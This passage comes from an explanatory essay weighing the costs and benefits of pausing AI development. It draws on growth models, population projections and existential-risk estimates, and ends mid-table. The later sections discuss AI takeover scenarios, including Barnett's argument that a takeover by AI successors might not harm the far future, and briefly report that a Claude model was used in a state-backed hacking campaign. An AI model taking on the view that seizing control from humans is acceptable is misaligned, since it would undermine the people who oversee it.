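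These results also let us compare the cost of slowing AI with the cost of spending on safety. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, as Coey reports it, AI makes output about 4% higher by 2040. Giving up that entire gain until then would cost less each year than the 8.1% of GDP that people should be willing to spend on average, so a slowdown would be cheaper than the spending if it improved safety as much. In the fast scenario, AI raises incomes so much by 2040 that a long slowdown would cost far more than the spending.

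## Does a world with slowing research and falling birth rates need AI?

Jones calculates break-even risks on the assumption that incomes would keep growing by 2% a year without AI. Some advocates of AI think this is too optimistic. Incomes rise in the long run because people find new ideas, but each new idea takes more researchers than the last, and the world's population will probably start to fall this century. If all of that is right, progress will fade without AI, and a society that gives up AI will also lose much of the growth that Jones assumes it would keep.

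### Harder ideas, more researchers

The best-known evidence that research is becoming less productive comes from computer chips. Engineers have kept doubling the density of chips for decades, a trend called Moore's law. But in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, fell by an average of more than 6% a year over about 45 years. They also found it falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms while research effort rose.

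Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, summarizes these case studies with a single number, β, of about 3. Each 1% improvement in technology makes the next 1% about 3% harder to find, so once technology is twice as good, the same percentage gain takes eight times the effort (2³). Research effort has to grow by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, to keep productivity growing by 1% a year.

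Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the chip study, questions whether a constant percentage should be the benchmark. Going from a thousand transistors to two thousand and going from a billion to two billion are both doublings, but the second adds a million times as many transistors. Measured by transistors added, today's researchers are far more productive than their predecessors. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't make 2% growth any easier to sustain, because that is also a percentage. Percentages are probably the better guide to well-being, since an extra dollar means less to people who are already rich.

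Growth has held up so far because the number of researchers kept rising. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a calculation that temporary sources, such as longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research, account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. The remaining 0.3 points are about what Jones's theory predicts for a population growing by 1% a year. The same blog mentions that drawing on the talent research has missed in China and India and among women could raise growth.

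### What happens when the population shrinks

In a simple version of Jones's model, everyone has some chance of finding an idea, and

growth rate of knowledge = α × N ÷ A^β

where N is the number of people, A is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. Suppose knowledge and incomes now grow by 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year. If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), growth shrinks in step with the population, to 0.5% after about 70 years and 0.25% after 140. These ever-smaller gains add up to a finite total, and incomes level off at e, or 2.7, times today's. If β is 3, they level off at (1 + 3)^(1/3), or 1.59 times today's. Jones's own range for this case is 60% to 90% above today's level, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work.

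The table shows incomes on these assumptions, with today's at 100.

| Years from now | Steady 1% growth | Population constant, ideas get harder | Population falls, ideas no harder | Population falls, ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 122 | 117 | 120 | 116 |
| 50 | 165 | 136 | 148 | 130 |
| 100 | 272 | 159 | 188 | 143 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 272 | 159 |

In this model, even a small population can raise incomes without limit if it holds steady, though growth keeps slowing. Incomes have an upper limit only if the population keeps shrinking, and even then the effect takes a long time to appear. With β at 3, a shrinking population leaves incomes only 4% lower after 50 years than a constant one would, because most of the slowdown over that period comes from research getting harder.

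Jones calls the outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate for a population that gradually vanishes. He finds that governments could return to lasting growth by raising the birth rate, for example with subsidies. But if they wait until technology is improving by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to decline, because an extra person then adds too little to what people already know. With his numbers, a society whose technology is improving by 1% a year would take roughly two centuries to reach that point. Jones says the results are not a forecast, and names AI as one of the things that could prove them wrong.

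AI's benefits would justify a higher extinction risk if growth without AI is fading. In Jones's growth-and-extinction model, the break-even risk for 10% growth at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to about 8% if growth without AI starts at 2% and fades as in the last column, with everything else unchanged.

### When the number of people will peak

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global fertility rate at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. It projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in projections a decade earlier. In its lower scenario, where birth rates fall faster than it expects, the population starts shrinking around the early 2060s, as Buchholz (2026) reports in *Global population growth is slowing*.

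The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak even sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056. Aris (2026) summarises their evidence in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Recent data from 37 countries show 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%, and the steepest declines are now in poorer countries, which forecasters had expected to keep the average up. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the world probably fell below replacement in 2026. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they warn against taking the year too literally because the gap between fertility and replacement is only a few hundredths of a child per woman, and the statistics are less precise than that.

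In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that depopulation is worth worrying about. On a long enough graph, they expect the population to look like a spike, a steep climb followed by an equally steep fall, because nothing automatically stops the decline at a comfortable level. If women everywhere had 1.6 children, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before, and the population would shrink by roughly 1% a year, the rate in the table. Spears and Geruso reject coercion, and they doubt that depopulation would help much with climate change, because it would come too late. They emphasise that people benefit from one another's existence, since a discovery or a vaccine costs the same to develop whether a billion people use it or ten billion.

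World population is only a rough guide to the number of researchers. Rich countries do much of the world's research and already have too few births to replace their populations, so the number of researchers could shrink before world population does. But it could also keep growing for decades after world population peaks if more people in India and Africa get the chance to do research.

### AI as a substitute for researchers

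In lecture slides from October 2025, Jones divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. As machines take over more tasks, the remaining researchers can concentrate on fewer of them, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. In the long run,

growth rate of knowledge = (boost from automation + growth in the number of researchers) ÷ β

The boost depends on the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and on how easily one task can substitute for another (the elasticity of substitution). If this elasticity is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 1% a year and β is 3. Knowledge can still grow by 1% a year if the boost is 4%, which requires machines to take over 2% of the remaining tasks each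 year. At that pace, machines would do half of today's human tasks after about 35 years. If machines did all the research, growth would no longer depend on the number of people and might accelerate without limit.

By this arithmetic, a world with a shrinking population needs steady automation of research, which systems well short of superintelligence could provide. Jones also raises the more pessimistic possibility that AI will only keep growth from slowing down, as electricity, semiconductors and the internet perhaps did before it. This would explain why 150 years of automation have not lifted American growth above 2%. In that case, AI's benefits would be large but easy to miss, because the growth rate would not appear to change.

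### Is standing still dangerous?

Stagnation might also threaten survival. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay put. Similarly, a civilisation that stopped advancing once it could build nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but before it had good defences against them, would remain exposed to them for as long as the stagnation lasted.

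The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument about wealth in a 2020 paper that Bostrom cites. He suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could improve the long-run odds of survival even if it added to the danger at first.

This is a state risk, so the total danger depends heavily on how long stagnation lasts. If the hazard rate from existing technologies were 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% over a thousand years of stagnation, about 10% over a century, and 0.2% over two years. The argument also assumes that the danger comes mainly from things people can already build. If it comes mainly from new inventions, slower research would make the world safer for a while. MacAskill's climber has a reason to keep going only if the next stretch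 of cliff is less dangerous than staying put, and people dispute whether that is true of superintelligence.

### Two years, twenty years or for ever

Stagnation adds almost nothing to the case against a two-year pause. The population is still growing, and even if it were already falling as fast as in the table, growth would slow only from 1% to 0.93% in that time. The pause still means lost lives and income, but the losses would be nearly as large in a world where research was thriving.

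After twenty years the effect is noticeable, with incomes in the table's last column about 5% lower than they would be with steady growth. Most of that gap would exist even with a constant population. On the UN's central projection, a twenty-year delay starting now would end almost four decades before the world's population peaks.

Jones's estimates of how slowly stagnation sets in are for a population falling by 1% a year, but his formula gives them only for a fall of 0.5%. At 0.5%, knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling if ideas get harder to find, and around 250 years if they don't. At 1%, the formula gives 49 to 73 years and 97 years. These times are much shorter, but still far longer than any pause that most advocates of caution propose.

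The argument is stronger against a delay of a century, partly because safety research needs people too. If the number of researchers is shrinking, each further decade of waiting will probably add less safety than the one before. The argument applies fully to a permanent ban on AI that can do research, unless birth rates recover or something else replaces the missing researchers. One possible replacement comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. According to Bostrom, they suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the transition to superintelligence, and such people could presumably do other research as well.

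A ban that covered only superintelligence would leave today's AI in use. If scientists' own estimates are right, it already lets them do about 21% more work, enough to offset 19 years of a 1% annual fall in the number of researchers. But because ideas also get harder to find, research effort per person must rise by 4% a year to keep knowledge growing by 1% a year. The 21% gain would cover only about five years of that rise. Existing AI can therefore postpone stagnation, but AI would have to keep improving to prevent it.

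### Would the chance come back?

A pause intended to be short would matter much more if it never ended. wolajacy expects a pause to bring a long AI winter, and thinks that once investment lost its momentum, only Moore's law would drive AI progress. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law takes more and more researchers, which makes that prospect worse.

Bostrom worries more about politics. He warns that a pause presented as brief could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, people think "not today".

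How likely this is depends on who pauses. Bostrom notes that if a leading developer pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. An international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Advocates of caution therefore face a trade-off, since the tight global enforcement that would make a pause effective would also make it harder to end.

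Even a small chance that a pause in AI development becomes permanent can outweigh a modest gain in safety. In Bostrom's simplest model, life without superintelligence is worth about 3% as much as life after superintelligence is developed successfully. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, a pause that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 16% would make people now alive worse off if it had more than about a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If the pause cut the risk from 50% to 25%, they could accept a chance of up to about 35%.

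In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the choice is between gambling on AI now and never having its benefits. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But the ban they propose has no end date, and other people would decide when to lift it. Their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would make restarting harder.

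After an ordinary pause, restarting should be much easier. Published papers, code, trained models and chip factories would survive, though the chips themselves wear out. Companies could keep selling their existing AI, which would give investors a reason to stay. AI research recovered from long funding slumps in the 1970s and around 1990, when it had far less to show investors than it does now. Those recoveries took years, however, and happened while the world's population was growing.

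Bostrom's list of dangers includes one that conflicts with the fear of a permanent winter. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could leap forward when it ends, leaving less time to adapt than steady progress would have. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it. A pause might end in paralysis or in a sudden leap, but an opponent of pausing can't treat both as likely outcomes of the same pause. A leap seems likelier than paralysis if the pause lasts a year or two and has a fixed end date, but paralysis is a serious possibility under a global prohibition with no end date.

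## Would advanced AI protect humanity from other catastrophes?

If AI development paused, governments would still have nuclear weapons, and biologists would keep getting better at engineering viruses. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might protect them from both, so delaying it could leave them exposed for longer. Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003 that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, and added in 2026 that it could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

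The dangers that already exist are state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed to them, while launching superintelligence is a step risk, which is incurred once, during the transition. This argument compares the risk of launching with the chance that humanity destroys itself some other way first, rather than mainly with ordinary deaths, as in the models for people alive today.

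### The launch date with the best odds

Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom cites, looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of reaching a safe future. In the model, a successful launch ends all existential risk and a failed one ends humanity. Until the launch, something else has a constant chance λ each year of ending humanity. If P(t) is the chance that a launch in t years succeeds, then

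chance of reaching a safe future = e^(−λt) × P(t)

Waiting lowers the first part and, if safety research makes progress, raises the second. The best date comes when P(t) is growing, in proportion to its size, at exactly the rate λ:

P′(t) ÷ P(t) = λ

Suppose launching advanced AI today has an 80% chance of success, and another year of work would raise that to 81%. The proportional gain is 1/80, or 1.25%, so humanity should wait unless other dangers have more than roughly a 1.25% chance of destroying it that year.

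If AI risk falls by a fraction s each year, and r = −ln(1 − s) as before, the risk at the best launch date is

p = λ/(λ + r)

This is Bostrom's formula with humanity's yearly risk in place of a person's, and it assumes that no risk remains after success. Humanity is much less likely to end in a given year than a person is to die, so the acceptable risk is much lower.

In the model, a permanent ban is never the best choice if a launch has any chance of success. Any constant yearly risk, however small, would eventually destroy humanity, so even a very dangerous launch is better than none. But the best choice can be to wait for decades before launching.

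### How large are the other risks?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 16.7%. According to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, he attributed about ten percentage points of this to AI, another three to engineered pandemics, and most of the rest to unforeseen and other human-made dangers. That leaves 6.7% for everything except AI, or roughly 0.07% a year.

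On this ground alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts AI risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the 0.76 points needed to offset a year of ordinary deaths. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, both thresholds halve, this one to about 0.035 points.

The next table applies the formula with safety progress of 10% a year.

| Yearly chance of another catastrophe | AI risk at the best launch date | Wait if AI risk starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 10% |
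|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (dangers that already exist) | 0.03% | 71 years | 56 years |
| 0.07% (all of Ord's risk except AI) | 0.7% | 41 years | 26 years |
| 1% (a government that fears for its own survival) | 9% | 17 years | 1.4 years |

With Ord's figures, protection from other catastrophes is a reason to launch advanced AI eventually but a poor reason to hurry. The model measures only humanity's survival, so it leaves out the roughly one third of people now alive who would die during a 41-year wait. For someone who considers only existing people, extinction risks other than AI raise the yearly death rate from 0.76% to about 0.83%. Smaller disasters add little. A pandemic that killed 25 million people once a century would kill an average of 0.003% of the population a year.

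The last row illustrates Binder's point that a government afraid of losing a nuclear war may face a much higher risk to itself than humanity does, and so may accept a more dangerous AI launch. If a new safety technique lowered AI risk from 15% to 5%, that government might launch AI at once, about 19 years too early for humanity as a whole.

The first row comes from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), which adds up Ord's estimates for dangers that already exist. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He puts it at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and the same for all other natural dangers combined, including asteroids. The total is about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that a year of AI alignment research would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point,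 about 300 times that total.

Nearly all of the other 0.07% comes from technologies that are still developing or not yet invented. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. These rounded figures add up to slightly more than his total. McAleese treats these dangers as further step risks and argues that their order matters. Superintelligence can guide humanity through the other inventions if it comes first, but if it comes last, people have to survive each of them unaided and then survive AI as well. However, building AI sooner so that it comes first leaves less time for safety work, which McAleese thinks could cancel the benefit or make things worse.

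Ord's estimates have not changed much. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer following the worst path and climate scientists had ruled out some of the more extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was also due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had supplied 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He described the changes in pandemic and AI risk as mixed.

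Even if the risk from nuclear war had tripled, the total yearly risk from everything except AI would rise only from 0.067% to 0.069%. That understates the danger of war, which can also lead countries to build other weapons or neglect safety. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (*#72*), Ord estimates that great-power wars account for more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. Some of this is AI risk, since countries at war would probably build AI less carefully.

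*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant as orders of magnitude, so the true figures could be several times larger or smaller. If the other risks were ten times as large, humanity would have about a 50% chance of destroying itself this century from causes other than AI. The acceptable AI risk would then be about 6%, still far below what many specialists expect from a launch today.

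### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Binder's model holds the other risks constant, but they could change as people get richer and invent more. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could carry humanity through its "time of perils", but conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simplified model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on which technologies exist, and society passes through the same stages however fast it moves. If one stage carries a 0.1% yearly risk and lasts 50 years, its total risk is about 5%. If society moves twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and its total risk is about 2.5%. If society stays at that stage forever, catastrophe is eventually certain.

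In this version, faster progress never lowers humanity's odds of long-term survival. Either the danger eventually fades towards zero and faster progress gets people to safety sooner, or it never does and nobody survives indefinitely at any speed. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument fails if the peak of danger is high enough. The height makes no difference if society has to cross the peak anyway, because crossing faster means less time in danger. But it matters a great deal if people can first lower the peak through safety research, as advocates of a pause want to do.

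Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the philosopher David Thorstad that writers have mostly asserted, without defending it, that danger will eventually fade. They argue that it will because safety is a luxury. As in Jones's models, people value survival more as they get richer, so they give up a growing share of their income for safety. Danger therefore rises at first and later falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve for pollution in some countries that grew rich.

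This result depends on several assumptions. The risk-aversion coefficient γ must be above 1, or the danger falls too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Safety spending must be able to reduce danger faster than new technology adds to it. The people in charge must spend sensibly, though they need not care much about the distant future.

In the paper's main example, γ is 1.5 and the current risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden leap of ten years' progress raises this by 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points for each year gained. This matches the threshold from Ord's figures. So even in a model where growth makes the world safer, a year of progress across the whole economy is worth giving up if that lowers AI risk by more than about 0.07 points.

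The example leaves out risk that comes from progress itself. Suppose humanity has to carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is just under 10% whether the experiments take one year or ten, so speed makes no difference. But if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, going faster raises the total. If doubling the pace of progress quadruples the yearly danger, society faces four times the danger for half as long, so the total risk doubles. The launch of superintelligence is mainly a risk that comes from progress itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress could help, harm or make no difference to this kind of risk.

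Good policy widens the range of cases in which faster progress is safe, but this result depends partly on the model's assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That assumption fits testing waste water for new viruses, but not protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, the safest rate can have an upper limit when rushed experiments are more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. This doesn't support 2PM's inference that slowing progress usually makes disaster more likely. If the safest growth rate were 1% a year and the actual rate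 2%, slowing down would make the world safer even though stopping would not.

Another newsletter, *AI acceleration*, uses the 2024 version to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. But the model's main results assume that technology advances evenly. In the paper's example of uneven progress, danger grows with technology while safety measures improve on their own schedule, so speeding up only the technology can turn a future that humanity might survive into one where catastrophe is certain. AI fits this example if alignment research needs time that extra computing power can't replace. The paper also says that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies and does not support the view in Andreessen's manifesto.

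The researcher Carl Shulman raised a further objection to the assumption of sensible policy in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety, but it doesn't stop rival countries from fearing each other, and a country that fears conquest may pay for dangerous weapons however rich it becomes.

### Danger before protection

AI may also increase the other risks before it reduces them, because systems that can help an attacker are likely to arrive before a superintelligence that could stop one. Ord makes this point about biology. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but AI could increase the number who know how. Suppose that one person in ten million would start one if they had the skills. If 10,000 people have the skills, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If AI gives the same skills to ten million people,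 the expected number rises to 1.

Ord also expects AI to speed up biology as a whole, which would leave less time to prepare for each new danger. That weakens the argument for getting superintelligence first, since the AI systems built along the way would also speed up the other technologies.

In May 2025, Anthropic released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.

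Supporters of faster AI development reply that defenders need the same models. An AI that can find a flaw in a program for a hacker can also find it for the program's owner, who can check the program before releasing it. This argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can often fix a flaw within days, although its customers may take months to install the fix. But even when researchers design a vaccine in days, they need months to test it and make enough for everyone.

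AI could also raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. An AI adviser might help leaders understand each other in a crisis. But Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 work on the race to AGI, that whoever built superintelligence first could gain a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival might attack to prevent that. The *AI acceleration* newsletter reports that he also warned of extreme risks if countries race through the final stages. So his own work on growth did not persuade him that the fastest route to superintelligence was the safest.

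Whether these dangers favour a pause depends on when the pause starts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state and step risk to AI itself. Each month that a dangerous model is in use adds state risk, and each advance to a stronger model adds step risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged unless researchers use the time to improve safety. A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but dangerous models already in use continue to add state risk.

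Pausing before AI can help people build weapons keeps the risk at its earlier, lower level, but pausing after such systems have spread could hold the world at its most dangerous point. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan to move fast to AGI and then wait, because the wait would come when attackers might have very capable tools and defenders had not yet caught up. Developers could reduce this danger by keeping the new system under tight control and letting defenders use it during the pause.

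### Protective uses first

People can speed up protective technologies without speeding up all the others. McAleese quotes Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to hold back technologies that raise existential risk and accelerate those that reduce it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach in 2023 called "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and ones that don't concentrate power. Andreessen argues for acceleration without selecting technologies in this way.

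Ord gives two examples for pandemics. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal an unknown virus in wastewater before anyone has symptoms. The other is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Both work against viruses that nobody has seen before, require little of the public and reduce everyday illness. Research on them also does little to help attackers.

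Neither measure needs superintelligence, so both could go ahead even if superintelligence were delayed. Reducing other risks this way would also make an early launch less beneficial. If measures like these halved the non-AI risks in Ord's estimate, the acceptable AI risk in Binder's model would fall from 0.7% to 0.3%, and the optimal delay would grow by about six and a half years.

Protective uses of general-purpose AI are harder to separate from harmful ones, because the skill that repairs a program can also break into one. Developers could still give a new model to hospitals, software companies and vaccine researchers several months before anyone else, and refuse requests that would help with weapons. This head start is useful only if defenders act on it before attackers get an equally capable model through theft or from a competing developer.

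*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that even a few years of such reordering could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near, and that it would only require directing effort towards goals other than speeding up science, not slowing science down. McAleese is less confident that countries could coordinate well enough to hold back every dangerous technology. But he thinks that even if they failed, delaying AI by an extra year might still reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of these technologies.

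## Do future generations change the answer?

On the impersonal view, the people who die waiting for advanced technology are only a small part of the loss from delay, much smaller than the people who might have existed if it had come sooner. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many of these potential lives each year of delay prevents and asked whether the number is a reason to hurry.

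Bostrom started with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Settling it a century late would forgo about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion for every second of delay. The loss would be larger if minds could be simulated. He assumed that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so the same stars could run 10³⁸ minds. Each second of delay would then forgo about 10²⁹ lives.

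### Ten million years for one percentage point

These numbers seem to make speed more valuable than almost anything else. Bostrom concluded the opposite, because a delay loses only the years of delay, while extinction loses everything that would have followed. Suppose civilisation could flourish for T years, each about as valuable as the next, and has a probability P of surviving to do so. If a delay raises that probability by x, then

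longest worthwhile delay = T × x ÷ (P + x)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion, x is 1% and P is 99%, the answer is 10 million years. If P is only 49%, it is 20 million. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. (The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use his title to mean the cost of extinction, though he coined it for the cost of delay.)

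The result depends on giving a life in a million years the same weight as a life today. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future is worth only about 100 years at full value, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of about one year. Jones's growth model is similarly sensitive to this rate. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, agrees with most moral philosophers that well-being shouldn't be discounted merely because it comes later. He cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others received a benefit, though they may prefer a treat for themselves today to one next year.

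Bostrom's ten million years is the delay that a one-percentage-point cut in total existential risk would justify, but a real delay would add to some of the other risks. On Ord's estimates, risks other than AI have a combined chance of about 0.07% a year of ending humanity's prospects. If that rate continues, a one-point cut in AI risk justifies a delay of only about 15 years. That is still about eleven times the 16 months it justifies if we count only people alive today and assume AI would end all deaths.

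Bostrom advised those who count only existing people to put more emphasis on speed and to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he considered comparable to world poverty or disease. But he also thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some of them would live to enjoy a spacefaring civilisation below about 1%. They might gain so much that even this small chance would dominate the calculation, and they would have to live long enough to benefit. His 2026 models quantify the trade-off between these two risks.

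His person-affecting view includes people who will be born later, but this makes little difference in practice. A pause in AI would change when couples meet and conceive, so before long different children would be born. The pause would make hardly anyone in the distant future better or worse off, because without it they would not have existed.

### What is a year's head start worth?

Economists often assume that progress is worth speeding up because life keeps getting better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord tests this by imagining that everything, from medicine to moral attitudes, moves ahead by one year. He finds that the value of this shift depends on how humanity ends.

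If progress moves forward by a year but humanity still ends on a fixed date, for example when an asteroid hits, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality. But if people eventually destroy themselves with something they invent, they also reach that invention a year sooner, so they skip a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

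Suppose the final year would be ten times as good as this one. Moving everything ahead by a year gains nine of today's years if the end date is fixed and loses one if it isn't, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of a fixed date is above 10%. Ord considers this argument a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but he doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely.

Neither result depends on how long humanity lasts, whereas the value of reducing extinction risk does. If a million good years lie ahead, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth as much as 12,500 extra years. Ord calculates that on this timescale a one-year advance is worth roughly a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which seems far easier to achieve. In his contribution to *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, he allows an exception if life keeps improving exponentially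 until the end, but considers that unlikely. By the same reasoning, a delay loses little value if the end date is fixed and may even be beneficial if it isn't.

This result can still apply even if AI could make all later progress faster, instead of moving it ahead once. A permanent speed-up can be worth much more, since its effects grow with the length of the future. But Ord points out that if people would have made the breakthrough later anyway, making it now only brings the speed-up forward. People would probably still develop AI after a pause of a few years, but not under a permanent ban.

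A pause in AI also differs from Ord's thought experiment because it holds back one technology while medicine, government and moral thinking continue to advance. Ord is more hopeful about such selective change, which can alter where humanity ends up as well as when it gets there. He favours progress and says his argument doesn't show that standing still is better. But someone who wants to accelerate AI for the sake of future generations has to show that it would make their future safer or better, because an earlier start is worth little.

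### If AI replaced humanity

Matthew Barnett, the accelerationist who debated Grace and Riggs over the value of a year's delay, denies that AI threatens future generations in the way an asteroid does. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Extinction matters more than everything else only if it ends all future value, as a large enough asteroid might.
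2. AI systems that destroyed humanity would survive it and would probably build a civilisation that could spread through space.
3. Nobody has good reason to expect that civilisation to be less valuable than a human one.
4. An AI takeover would therefore be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not for the far future.
5. Delay harms the same eight billion people, so the decision depends on which harm to them is greater.

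Whether AI systems would outlive humanity and build anything is an empirical question. How valuable their civilisation would be is partly an empirical question too, since it depends on whether they would have experiences and what they would want. It is also partly a moral question, because people disagree about whether it matters who has those experiences.

Toby Tremlett, who works for the forum where the post appeared, doubted that AI would outlive humanity in every case. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could keep themselves running without people. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would stop and the AI would shut down too, so the loss would be as complete as after an asteroid.

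AI successors might also have no experiences. Bostrom has called such a future "a Disneyland without children", full of marvels that nobody is there to enjoy. Barnett thinks this worry wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce experiences that matter. But even if machines can be conscious, his argument also requires that the particular machines that took over be conscious and have lives worth living. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, suggested that they might have only brief flashes of experience while carrying out a task, or might suffer until people approved of their work.

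Conscious successors could still pursue worthless ends. Critics of Barnett's argument expect AI systems to care about different things from people, which would make the future worse by human standards. Barnett replies that developers train these systems on human writing, and that the systems' values could turn out better or worse than ours. He would suspend judgement because there is so little evidence.

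David Denkenberger, a researcher on global catastrophes, replied that suspending judgement isn't enough. He argued that the two futures are so large that a takeover would have enormous long-run consequences unless their values differed by less than one part in a billion. Barnett answered that people will probably lose control eventually anyway, so preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. Denkenberger agreed, but said that even a tiny chance of keeping control for good makes the stakes astronomical.

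Denkenberger is right about the stakes, but delay puts astronomical value at risk too. If a pandemic or war ends civilisation during a pause, neither people nor AI will fill the galaxies. Let w be the value of an AI civilisation as a share of a human one, and q the chance that people would keep control for good if they avoided a takeover now. If other catastrophes have a 0.07% chance of ending everything each year, a year's delay is good for the far future if it cuts takeover risk by more than about

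0.07 points × (q + (1 − q) × w) ÷ (q × (1 − w))

For example, if w is 50% and q is 100%, a takeover loses only half of what another catastrophe would. The delay therefore has to remove twice as much takeover risk, or 0.14 points. The table gives the required cut in percentage points for other values, assuming takeover risk starts fairly low.

| Value of an AI civilisation (w) | Control would last (q = 100%) | q = 10% | q = 1% |
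|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
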